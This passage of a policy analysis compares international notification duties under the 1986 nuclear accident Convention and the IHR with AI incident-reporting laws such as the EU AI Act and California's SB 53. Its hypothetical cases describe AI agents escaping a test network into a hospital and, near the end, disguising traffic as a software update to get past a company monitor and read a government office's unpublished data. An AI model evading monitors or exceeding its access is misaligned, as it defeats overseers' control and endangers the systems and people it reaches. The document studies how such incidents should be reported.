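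The Convention contains no penalty for failing to notify. Article 11 lets a state take a dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but only if the parties haven't settled it within a year of the request for consultations. A state can also opt out of both procedures when it joins. For a state that hasn't opted out, the prospect of a judgment some years later is a weak penalty for concealment. The Convention also doesn't protect a state that notifies. That state can give the details in confidence, but other states can still ban its food exports or its tourists.

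The Convention therefore leaves states' incentives to notify or to conceal largely unchanged. Even assistance falls under a separate convention, which states adopted at the same session.

### When the IHR require a notification

The IHR cover more kinds of event than the Convention. They also have more parties, 197 compared with 133, partly because of how states join. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's annual meeting of member states, adopts the Regulations, which then bind every member that doesn't object by a deadline.

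An "event" under the International Health Regulations (IHR) is a manifestation of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". A laboratory leak that has infected nobody yet could qualify, so the definition covers some near misses. A state must notify the WHO of every event on its territory that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern, meaning one that endangers other states and may need a joint response. Annex 2 contains a flow chart for identifying these events.

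Four diseases skip the questions in the chart. A single case of smallpox, of polio caused by wild poliovirus, of human influenza caused by a new subtype, or of SARS is always notifiable. For a second group, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials always have to work through four questions, and they do the same for any other event of potential international concern:

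1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

Two yes answers are enough, and any two will do. Of the 16 possible sets of answers, 11 lead to notification.

As under the Convention, the state itself judges the event, and words such as "serious" and "significant" are open to argument. But the four questions limit how far a reluctant state can get with such arguments. If an honest official would answer yes to exactly two, the state can escape the duty by changing one answer, but if the honest answer to all four is yes, it has to change three. Avoidance is therefore easiest for borderline events and hard for obvious ones, and for the four listed diseases the state can dispute only the diagnosis. Researchers have used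 scenarios to test whether officials in different countries answer the questions alike.

Under the fourth question, a high risk of trade and travel restrictions is a reason why the state must notify. These restrictions are also the main penalty for reporting an outbreak, so the events a government most wants to hide for economic reasons are more likely to meet the threshold.

Similar questions could work for AI, as the hospital case shows. State A's government could tell from the company's logs that the intrusion was unusual and that other copies of the agent might get into networks in other countries. It could then answer yes to two of the questions without knowing whether any patient had been harmed.

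States must notify within 24 hours, but in the text as the Council of the EU reproduces it, that period runs from the "assessment of public health information", not from the first case. Under Annex 1, national authorities should be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, so a notification can arrive three days after they first heard of the outbreak and still be on time. Annex 1 sets no limit in hours for the earlier steps, from the clinic to the national authorities, but local health workers are to report essential information "immediately".

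The 1986 Convention has no equivalent of these earlier steps. Article 5 of the IHR requires each state to build the capacity to detect outbreaks, assess them and report them to higher authorities, at every level down to the village health worker. This duty counters the wilful ignorance in the models, but only weakly, because states had five years to comply and could obtain up to four more, and the text sets no penalty for failure.

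### What the WHO can do without a notification

Articles 9 and 10 are the main clauses that raise the chance of detection. The WHO doesn't have to wait for the government concerned and can take up reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press. Other states must also tell the WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, if they find infected travellers or contaminated goods arriving from abroad. The procedure then goes as follows:

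1. The WHO asks the state where the event is said to be happening to verify the report.
2. The state has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to hand over the information it has.
3. If the event may be an international emergency, the WHO offers to help assess it, if necessary on the spot.
4. If the state turns the offer down, the WHO should tell other states what it knows when the size of the risk justifies it.

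A government that hopes to keep an outbreak secret may therefore have to choose, within a day, between admitting it and giving a false answer to a formal question. It can still lie, since the WHO's experts have no right of entry and the text provides no punishment for lying. But a lie leaves a written record and is harder than silence to pass off later as a slow assessment.

Before acting on an unofficial report, the WHO must try to verify it with the state concerned, which also gives that state some warning. The WHO may keep its source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A doctor or official thinking of contacting the WHO without the government's knowledge has to take this into account.

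Article 11 reduces the reporting penalty by keeping early notifications fairly quiet. The WHO may not make the information in a notification generally available to other states until one of four conditions holds:

- it has declared an international emergency;
- it has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally;
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the means to carry them out;
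- the traffic involved calls for immediate international controls.

The WHO must consult the state before releasing any information or declaring an emergency, but the state can't veto either. If the state and the WHO's Director-General can't agree within 48 hours on whether to declare an emergency, the Director-General makes the final decision after a committee of experts gives its advice.

Article 11's confidentiality gives states some reason to report an event early, while it is still small. That protection ends once the outbreak becomes an international emergency, when trade and travel bans are likely to be most expensive. Article 11 therefore gives a government that already knows it has a major outbreak little reason to report it.

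### Limits on what other states may do

Under Article 43, a state may go further than the WHO recommends, but its measures must rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and be no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. A state that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them, for more than 24 hours must inform the WHO within 48 hours and explain its reasons, unless the WHO recommended the measure. It must review the measure within three months. A country affected by the measure can ask for consultations.

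Article 43 is meant to reduce the reporting penalty. In the models' example without a concealment penalty, cutting the reporting penalty from 10 to 5 would lower the chance of detection needed for a state to notify from 0.80 to 0.60. But the reduction depends on other governments complying, and if they don't, the WHO can only "request" that they reconsider. A health minister deciding whether to notify has to guess how frightened foreign governments will be, and Article 43 gives only a modest reason to expect restraint.

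Article 43 also applies to measures against countries that have not notified, so it could restrain the preemptive sanctions that encourage reporting in Malani and Laxminarayan's model. The IHR do not protect notifying states more than silent ones, which a rule meant to encourage notification would do.

Dispute settlement is weaker under the IHR than under the Convention. The Convention's procedures bind a state unless it opts out, whereas arbitration under Article 56 of the IHR binds only states that have accepted it in a written declaration. States may also agree to let the Director-General try to settle a dispute.

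### The 2024 amendments

States had a chance to strengthen these clauses after COVID-19, and they proposed more than 300 changes. The Assembly adopted a much shorter list by consensus on 1 June 2024. The Director-General sent the amendments to governments in a circular on 19 September 2024 (WHO, 2024), and they entered into force a year later.

The amendments made little difference to notification. The 24-hour deadline and the rule of two yes answers stayed. For events below the threshold, or too unclear to assess, Article 8 used to say that a state "may" keep the WHO advised. It now says that a state "should" do so in a timely manner. If a state refuses the WHO's offer of help and the risk is great enough, the WHO now "should" share what it knows, where previously it "may" have done so. The WHO must now pass a notification on to any international organisation responsible for the subject,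 where previously it only had to inform the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The larger changes allow the Director-General to declare a "pandemic emergency", a new top level of alert, and require states to designate a national authority to coordinate their work under the IHR. They also add provisions on financing and on fair access to medicines and vaccines.

The proposals that negotiators rejected or weakened are better evidence of how much states will accept. The negotiators rejected an "early action alert" for events short of an international emergency. Several proposals would have narrowed the discretion in Article 43, but the only one adopted lets the Director-General facilitate talks between the states concerned. The United States and the European Union wanted a stronger mechanism for checking compliance, but the resulting committee is to be "facilitative and consultative in nature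 only" and must work in a "non-punitive" manner. States reached this compromise a few years after a pandemic, when the case for penalties was about as strong as it is likely to get.

Eleven states still rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because they first needed parliamentary approval. The objections of Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have been political and mostly about sovereignty. Canada has since accepted the amendments, which took effect there on 19 May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News. For states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments in 2022, the new ones take effect later, on 19 September 2026, unless the state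 objected by 19 March, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service. A state that rejects the amendments remains bound by the older text, which contains the same 24-hour duty.

### The United States and the WHO

The United States and the WHO disagree about whether the country is still a member. President Trump gave a year's notice of withdrawal in January 2025. That July, his administration formally rejected the 2024 amendments, as reported in New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. In January 2026, the administration declared the withdrawal complete. The WHO replied that the withdrawal would not be complete until the United States paid its debts, which CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts at $278 million.

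The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, provided it first met its financial obligations for the current year. The WHO's Executive Board avoided the question of US withdrawal in February, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May, an Assembly committee agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if US dues remain unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, concluded that "for WHO the US is still a member", according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026).

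If the WHO is right, the United States still has to notify it of outbreaks under the older version of the IHR. If Washington is right, its duties are unclear, because states outside the WHO can be parties to the IHR but the text doesn't say what happens to a party that leaves the organisation. Either way, the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based, has shown that it is willing to leave an international body with a much longer record than any AI institution could have.

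### What states accepted

Most of both texts covers contact points, the standard contents of a notification, and how it is relayed. These provisions help a government that wants to give warning but can't find the right office outside working hours. Deadlines help such a government too, but a deadline in hours also makes a breach easier to prove, so other states can more easily treat silence as concealment.

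The Convention on its own fits either diagnosis. Its lack of penalties might mean that negotiators saw a coordination problem, which needs none, or a collaboration problem for which they couldn't agree on a remedy. The IHR are harder to read as a pure coordination device. If every government wanted to report its outbreaks, there would be little reason to let the WHO act on rumours, set governments a 24-hour deadline to answer its questions and tell other states when one refuses help. States accepted outside detection and some restraint on their own reactions, but have so far not accepted punishment for concealment in either text.

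| | 1986 Convention | IHR |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An accident in a listed facility or activity, with an actual or likely release that may cross a border and could be significant for another state's radiological safety | One case of any of four diseases, or two yes answers to the four questions in Annex 2 |
| **Judge** | The state responsible for the facility or activity | The state where the event occurs; the WHO can query its judgment, and the Director-General decides whether there is an international emergency |
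| **Deadline** | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 24 hours after assessment; also 24 hours to answer a request for verification |
| **Verification** | None; the Agency passes on what it receives | The WHO can use unofficial reports and demand a reply, but needs consent to send experts |
| **Protection for the notifier** | The state can give details in confidence; no limit on other states' bans | Confidentiality until one of four conditions holds; other states' restrictions need scientific grounds |
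| **Sanction** | None; arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, unless the state has opted out | None; arbitration only if the state has accepted it |

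## What AI laws require developers and governments to report

Governments bound by the 1986 Convention and the IHR can usually learn what has happened from their own inspectors or doctors. With an AI incident, a government mostly depends on the developer. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a duty to report can be enforced in practice only if it has four elements: someone to report to, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for staying silent. A warning to another country needs a fifth element, a duty on the government that receives the report to pass it on.

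### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act's main reporting duty is Article 73. It applies to providers, usually the developers, of "high-risk" AI systems on the EU market. These include systems used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and some AI components of regulated products. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a product-safety regulator, of the member state where it occurred. In the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

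- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes until it has informed the authorities, which gives it a practical reason to report early.

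It is hard to say whether this duty has started. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But it did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that kept their original date began to apply on 2 August 2026.

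But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Most likely, Article 73 is formally in force but few providers, if any, have to report under it before December 2027. A system launched before then might never come under the duty if its provider doesn't change its design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

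Official guidance that might have cleared this up was due in August 2025. The Commission issued a draft that September, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the final version was still unpublished in late July 2026.

Article 73 also leaves many incidents to other laws. If a provider of a system for one of the listed uses already has an equivalent reporting duty under EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Providers of AI in medical devices also have to report only these breaches under the article. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives critical infrastructure under the NIS-2 cyber-security directive as an example of an equivalent duty, so the two-day limit may apply less often than one would expect from the text. Article 73 does not apply to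 AI in aircraft or, since the Omnibus, machinery, although the Commission must write comparable rules for machinery that apply by August 2028. Governments may still hear of such incidents, but the reports go to different offices, which makes it harder to notice that the same AI model caused several of them.

### The EU's rule for general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the time limit as "without undue delay", so a developer that waits three weeks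 to finish its own inquiry can argue that it needed the time.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives its signatories a staged timetable for reporting. It covers near misses only indirectly. According to Schwab and colleagues, a near miss matters only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that it materially undermines the developer's earlier case for accepting the model's risks. The developer makes that judgment about its own model. To make reporting less daunting, the Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but customers and journalists may still treat it as one.

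Some companies build both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system that runs on it. Since the Omnibus, most of them report incidents with such a system to the AI Office instead of a national authority, within Article 73's time limits. For these systems the AI Office can also inspect premises in the EU, copy records and order a company to preserve its data. It can fine a company daily until the company submits to an inspection. These powers raise the chance of detection, but many leading developers keep their engineers and logs in the United States, where the AI Office can demand information but has no right to enter premises.

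### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

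1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

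Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report even if it causes no actual harm. If a thief copies the weights of a leading model, the developer has no duty to report the theft until someone is hurt, although other governments would want to know long before then. Developers also don't have to report deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exemption is reasonable, since developers run such evaluations to find deceptive behaviour, but the developer initially decides what an evaluation was designed to elicit.

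New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq (April 2026), adopts California's definition, so it has the same gaps. An earlier version tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

### China and the middle powers

China's cyber-security law covers some AI incidents. Under rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China in September 2025, network operators must report serious cyber-security incidents to the authorities within hours. These rules seem better suited to getting reports from victims than from developers. A Chinese hospital that suffered an intrusion by an AI agent would probably have to report it, whatever the cause, but a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a hospital abroad might argue that its own network had suffered no incident. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025,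 lists AI among the risks to prepare for, but mainly directs officials rather than companies.

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "middle powers", including the EU, that have no leading AI developer of their own. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting. Canada, Switzerland, Taiwan and five other jurisdictions have none, and France and Germany rely on EU law. Of the 27 provisions, 19 set no consequence for failing to report. Only nine apply to the provider, and of those, only three are binding and in force, all of them from the EU.

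A Brazilian rule on generative AI in the courts comes close to a complete reporting duty, with a 72-hour deadline and corrective orders. However, it requires public bodies to report to another part of the same state, and it doesn't cover the companies that build the models.

Several countries handle AI incident reports through channels they built for other purposes. India's cyber-security agency requires reports within six hours, and in Israel some AI-related reports go through the rules against money laundering. Reusing a channel is quick and cheap because the regulator already knows the firms and has powers over them. But the channel usually keeps its original triggers, so an AI incident that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however severe it is.

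South Korea's 2025 AI law places binding obligations on developers of powerful models but creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Voluntary guidelines for the country's financial sector ask firms to report at once if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has happened or may happen. The guidelines cover near misses more clearly than anything in EU law, but they apply only to financial companies.

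### Reasons not to report

A developer that doesn't want to report an incident can often argue that these laws don't apply. The easiest argument is that nothing serious enough to report has happened. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions, and three of California's four categories require actual harm.

If harm has occurred, the developer can dispute how bad it was. The AI Act's definition relies on the word "serious", and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies applying that threshold uniformly as a key problem. For infrastructure, the disruption must also be irreversible, as in the OECD paper's definition. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of EU and Californian law that found no mechanism in either for combining related incidents that each fall below the threshold. A developer whose agent knocks out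 the computers of forty clinics for an hour each may therefore have nothing to report.

A developer can also argue that it need not report an incident because its system did not cause the harm. The AI Act covers harm that a system leads to "indirectly" and requires only a reasonable likelihood of a link, but that link may still be hard to establish. If a patient dies after doctors have spent a night without blood results, for example, the developer can attribute the death to the patient's illness or to the hospital's lack of a backup.

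The causal question also affects when the time limits start. The 15 days in Article 73 run from when the provider "becomes aware of the serious incident", and an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm. A provider can therefore at least argue that the 15 days did not start until it had linked the system to the harm, which gives it a reason to investigate slowly.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, if the provider doesn't answer it within 24 hours. This limits the delay for a hospital that bought the faulty system, but it doesn't help a hospital that an outside AI agent broke into, because that hospital isn't a deployer and may not know that AI was involved.

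Many incidents fall outside the AI Act. Article 2, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a system reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. Article 73's reporting duty covers only systems "placed on the Union market", so a model that a company uses only internally seems to fall outside it. Developers usually test and use their newest models themselves before selling them, so the duty may not cover the most capable systems when their developers understand them least. California's SB 53 has an advantage here because its incident categories don't depend on whether a model is on sale.

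Reporting rules also leave a gap for military systems. The AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea's law has a similar exclusion, and the government sets its scope by decree. States made the same choice in 1986, when they left nuclear weapons out of the duty to notify other states of nuclear accidents. Military and civilian uses are harder to separate for AI, because an army and a hospital can use the same model, and a fault that appears in one setting may well exist in the other.

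### From the first government to the next

Even a complete and punctual report may go no further than the office that receives it.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Time limit | Who must hear next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 15, 10 or 2 days | The Commission |
| AI Act, Article 75(1a), added by the Omnibus | AI Office | 15, 10 or 2 days | Authority of the member state where the provider or its representative is based |
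| AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Nobody named in the article |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours | No foreign government |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act avoids part of the problem of getting states to notify each other. If a high-risk system from an American company harms patients in Portugal, the company must report to the Portuguese authority, so Portugal doesn't have to wait for the US government to notify it. The EU can insist on this because companies want access to its market. A small country acting alone has much less bargaining power.

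Portugal must then notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has taken action itself. The Commission can warn the other members if it knows whom to contact. In late July 2026, almost a year after the deadline for naming supervisory authorities, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had formally notified a single point of contact, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally. This is a clear coordination failure, since EU governments have little to gain from leaving the post vacant.

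When the AI Office receives a report, Article 75(1a) requires it to promptly pass the relevant information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Ireland and the patients are in Portugal, the AI Office must inform Ireland. It can also tell Portugal, and the EU's general procedures for dangerous products may lead it to do so. But the rule that sent the report directly to the affected state no longer applies to these systems.

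None of these articles requires anyone to warn a country outside the EU. Article 73 doesn't seem to require reporting incidents outside the EU to an EU government either, because reports go to the member state where the incident occurred. If a French company's system harms patients in Brazil, there is no such member state. Like state A in the hospital case, France could then have the developer on its territory but receive no report.

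Confidentiality rules also make voluntary warnings harder. Article 78 of the AI Act protects the information that authorities collect, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* lists trade secrets and national security among the interests to be protected. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, the Commission and member states "may" exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only under an arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article preserves existing rights and obligations to issue warnings, so an official could probably tell Brazil that a system is dangerous, but might hesitate to send the logs that would help Brazilian engineers find the system in their networks.

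In addition, the AI Office may use information it gathers with its investigative powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. It is debatable whether a warning to a foreign government counts as such a purpose, and a cautious lawyer might advise against giving one.

The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect a company's information before any foreign government has heard of the incident, whereas the confidentiality clause in the IHR applies once a state has notified the WHO. The AI Act's rules may encourage companies to report to the EU, but they also make it harder to warn anyone outside the EU.

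Under SB 53, developers report to a California state agency that usually handles emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires. The agency can forward reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. A foreign government would normally expect a warning to come from the federal government, so even after a developer reports, the warning depends on the state agency choosing to forward the report and the federal government choosing to share it.

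### What never reaches the government

Suppose the company in the hospital case is in California and the hospital is in Portugal. The agent broke in during a test, and the laboratory system was down for two days. As far as anyone knows, no patient was harmed.

Under SB 53 the company probably has nothing to report, because nobody stole the weights, nobody was killed or injured, and the agent left through a gap in the test network without deceiving anyone. Article 73 doesn't apply, because the agent was not a high-risk system on the EU market. If the model was unreleased, Article 55 probably doesn't apply either. If the model was already on sale in Europe, the company can argue that the disruption was reversible. Its case for not reporting may be weakest on patient records, because if the agent read any, the incident may have breached the EU's data-protection rules and with them an obligation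 that protects fundamental rights.

If a patient did suffer an injury because of the outage, the company would find it much harder to deny that it had lost control of a model and caused bodily injury. The company could still take up to 15 days to report, unless the danger was imminent. Even if California and the US government each took only one more day to pass the report on, Portugal might hear about the agent 17 days after the company did. By then the hospital would have rebuilt its server, perhaps without closing the route the agent had used.

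An incident will reliably be reported to another state only if it meets both the domestic threshold for a report and the international threshold for a notification. A government may learn of an incident without a required report, but it can't count on this. Even if the United States and China agreed to tell each other about every near miss, the US government would learn of almost none of them through California's law.

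A notification treaty could give governments a reason to keep their domestic reporting laws narrow. If another state complains, a government with a weak law can truthfully reply that no company told it about the incident. It then escapes the penalty for concealment, like a state in the models that never looked for incidents. The IHR oblige states to build detection capacity, and the equivalent for AI would be a clause requiring each state to make its developers report incidents, with a domestic threshold at least as low as the international one.

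## Scenario tests of reporting thresholds

When a government says that an incident fell below the reporting threshold, outsiders can seldom tell whether another official would have agreed. Researchers can partly answer this by applying a reporting rule to a set of events and recording which ones it covers. Most drills don't test this. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Li and Li, 2019) describes simulation exercises that check whether countries and the WHO can reach each other. Such a drill would reveal a wrong phone number, but it wouldn't show whether an official would decide that there was nothing to report.

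### Ten invented health events

In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested whether officials in different countries apply the IHR alike. They invited the national contact points of 193 states to judge ten invented events, and 142 did so between November 2009 and January 2010. For each event, the officials said whether it met each of the four criteria in Annex 2, two of which are enough to require notification, and whether a country should notify it. Seven public health experts answered the same questions, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the experts gave it.

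The experts considered five events notifiable and four not. They couldn't agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

| Experts' verdict | Events | Officials who agreed (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 5 | 82% | 76–91% |
| Don't notify | 4 | 51% | 42–60% |

The typical official recognised four of the five notifiable events but correctly judged only two of the other four as not notifiable, so most mistakes would have led to unnecessary notifications to the WHO.

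Officials agreed when common sense was enough to answer the question. Hardly anyone disputed that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious, or that injuries from an accidental explosion don't spread abroad. They disagreed when the answer depended on a cut-off that Annex 2 doesn't supply, such as whether a moderate rise in dengue cases is serious. They disagreed most on the third question, whether there is a significant risk of international spread. On ten of the 36 judgements about single criteria, fewer than 60 percent of officials gave the same answer. Five of those ten concerned international spread, including one about a SARS-like pneumonia that had killed health workers.

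At least once, 64 percent of officials also overrode the rule by making a decision that contradicted their own answers to the four questions. They found two or more criteria met in 71 percent of assessments but called the event notifiable in only 66 percent. These overrides weren't necessarily bad judgement, because if officials had followed the rule strictly, the typical official would have cleared only one of the four harmless events and caught hardly any more of the notifiable ones. But an official who wants to protect the tourist season can use the same discretion to avoid reporting an event.

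*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested Annex 2 on 175 past cases of new or growing infections. One investigator applied the rule strictly, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which cases had been of international concern. The rule flagged 44 of the 46 cases that the experts judged to be of international concern, and 80 of the other 129. The investigator's answers on international spread matched the experts' verdict in 81 percent of cases, but those on seriousness matched in only about half. The poor match on seriousness is discouraging for AI laws, which rely heavily on the word "serious".

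### Ten AI incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran a similar exercise for AI, using a rule of their own. It sorts incidents into three groups. "Escalate" means that an incident needs international coordination, "alert" that other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" that no international response is necessary. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

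1. **AI causation:** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope:** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. **Immediate escalation:** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, the incident escalates at once, with or without confirmed harm.
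4. **Pattern:** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. **Harm:** Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread:** Does containment require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility:** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** Did a closely averted incident reveal a flaw that affects other systems or countries?

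The team applied the criteria to ten incidents. An incident that causes severe harm and meets the sixth criterion is escalated. A near miss that meets the eighth leads to an alert.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate |
| Mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate |
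| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Planting of pro-Kremlin disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a person who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets | Discard |
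| OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Some of these results are less secure than they appear in the table. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none, and the framework has no rule for combining categories. They reached escalation only after the team assessed many small harms together, so the assessors' judgement seems to have mattered more than the written scale. Help with a chemical weapon leads straight to escalation, but only once the assessor has established that AI played a part, so the ricin plot apparently failed the first criterion. Other governments might well want to hear of such a plot while the police are still examining the suspects' computers.

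The team that designed the rule also judged the scenarios, and acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. Haustein and colleagues could compare answers with those of an independent panel, but the AI exercise provides no evidence of how often the framework would raise a false alarm. The exercise is mainly useful for showing where rules fail.

### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues found four patterns in current rules, including the AI Act and SB 53, that lead to under-detection. One is requiring confirmed harm for dangers that a developer can see only at an early stage. Their main example is SB 53's clause on stolen weights, but they cite the wrong definition. They give the condition as "death, bodily injury, or property damage", which comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers, as the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. The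 duty to report uses a separate definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers a theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief used a stolen model to wipe a company's records, the developer would have nothing to report under this clause. Correcting the error strengthens their argument, because the law is less strict than they describe.

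The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) appears to make the same mistake, using the whistleblower wording in its account of the reporting duty. Gomez and colleagues also present 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage as SB 53's thresholds. Those figures define a "catastrophic risk", a term used in two of the four reporting categories. A single bodily injury is enough in the other two.

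Judging each incident separately can also miss harm. At the peak, users made about 6,700 deepfakes an hour with Grok. One image might score level 2 or 3, but the images together were a severe incident. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause.

Some thresholds are also impossible to test in practice. To apply the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. DORA uses numerical thresholds that a firm can check, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. A firm may hurry to restore its service before 24 hours have passed to avoid reporting, but that also helps its clients.

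The last pattern is applying rules written for events to harms that continue without a clear beginning. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule written for events would apply to this either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest reacting to an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. This requires a baseline, and the developers hold most of the data. The figure also includes users whose troubles have nothing to do with a chatbot, so a sudden rise would not establish the cause. This pattern probably matters least for notification between states, because an urgent warning adds little when the harm has been going on for years.

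### One intrusion, four tests

In a hypothetical case, a company in state A gives an AI agent a routine research task. The agent finds a weakness in the website of state B's statistics office and uses it to read tables that the office has not yet published. It labels its traffic as a software update to get past the company's monitor. The site stays up, and the agent changes nothing and takes no personal data, although the server holds citizens' survey answers. The company finds all this in its logs the next day.

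Four tests give different answers. To compare only the thresholds, assume that each test covers every kind of system, including unreleased ones.

The **Article 73-style test** is not met, because nobody is hurt, no infrastructure fails, and the office suffers no serious damage to property. It would be met if the assessor decided that exposing the survey answers, even though the agent didn't take them, breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights.

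**SB 53-style test.** Without a death or injury, only the deception category could apply. The agent misled the monitor outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception, so the company must report if the agent's behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company will argue that it doesn't, because reading statistics doesn't cause deaths. A critic could reply that an agent which evades its monitor to enter one government computer might do the same at a power station.

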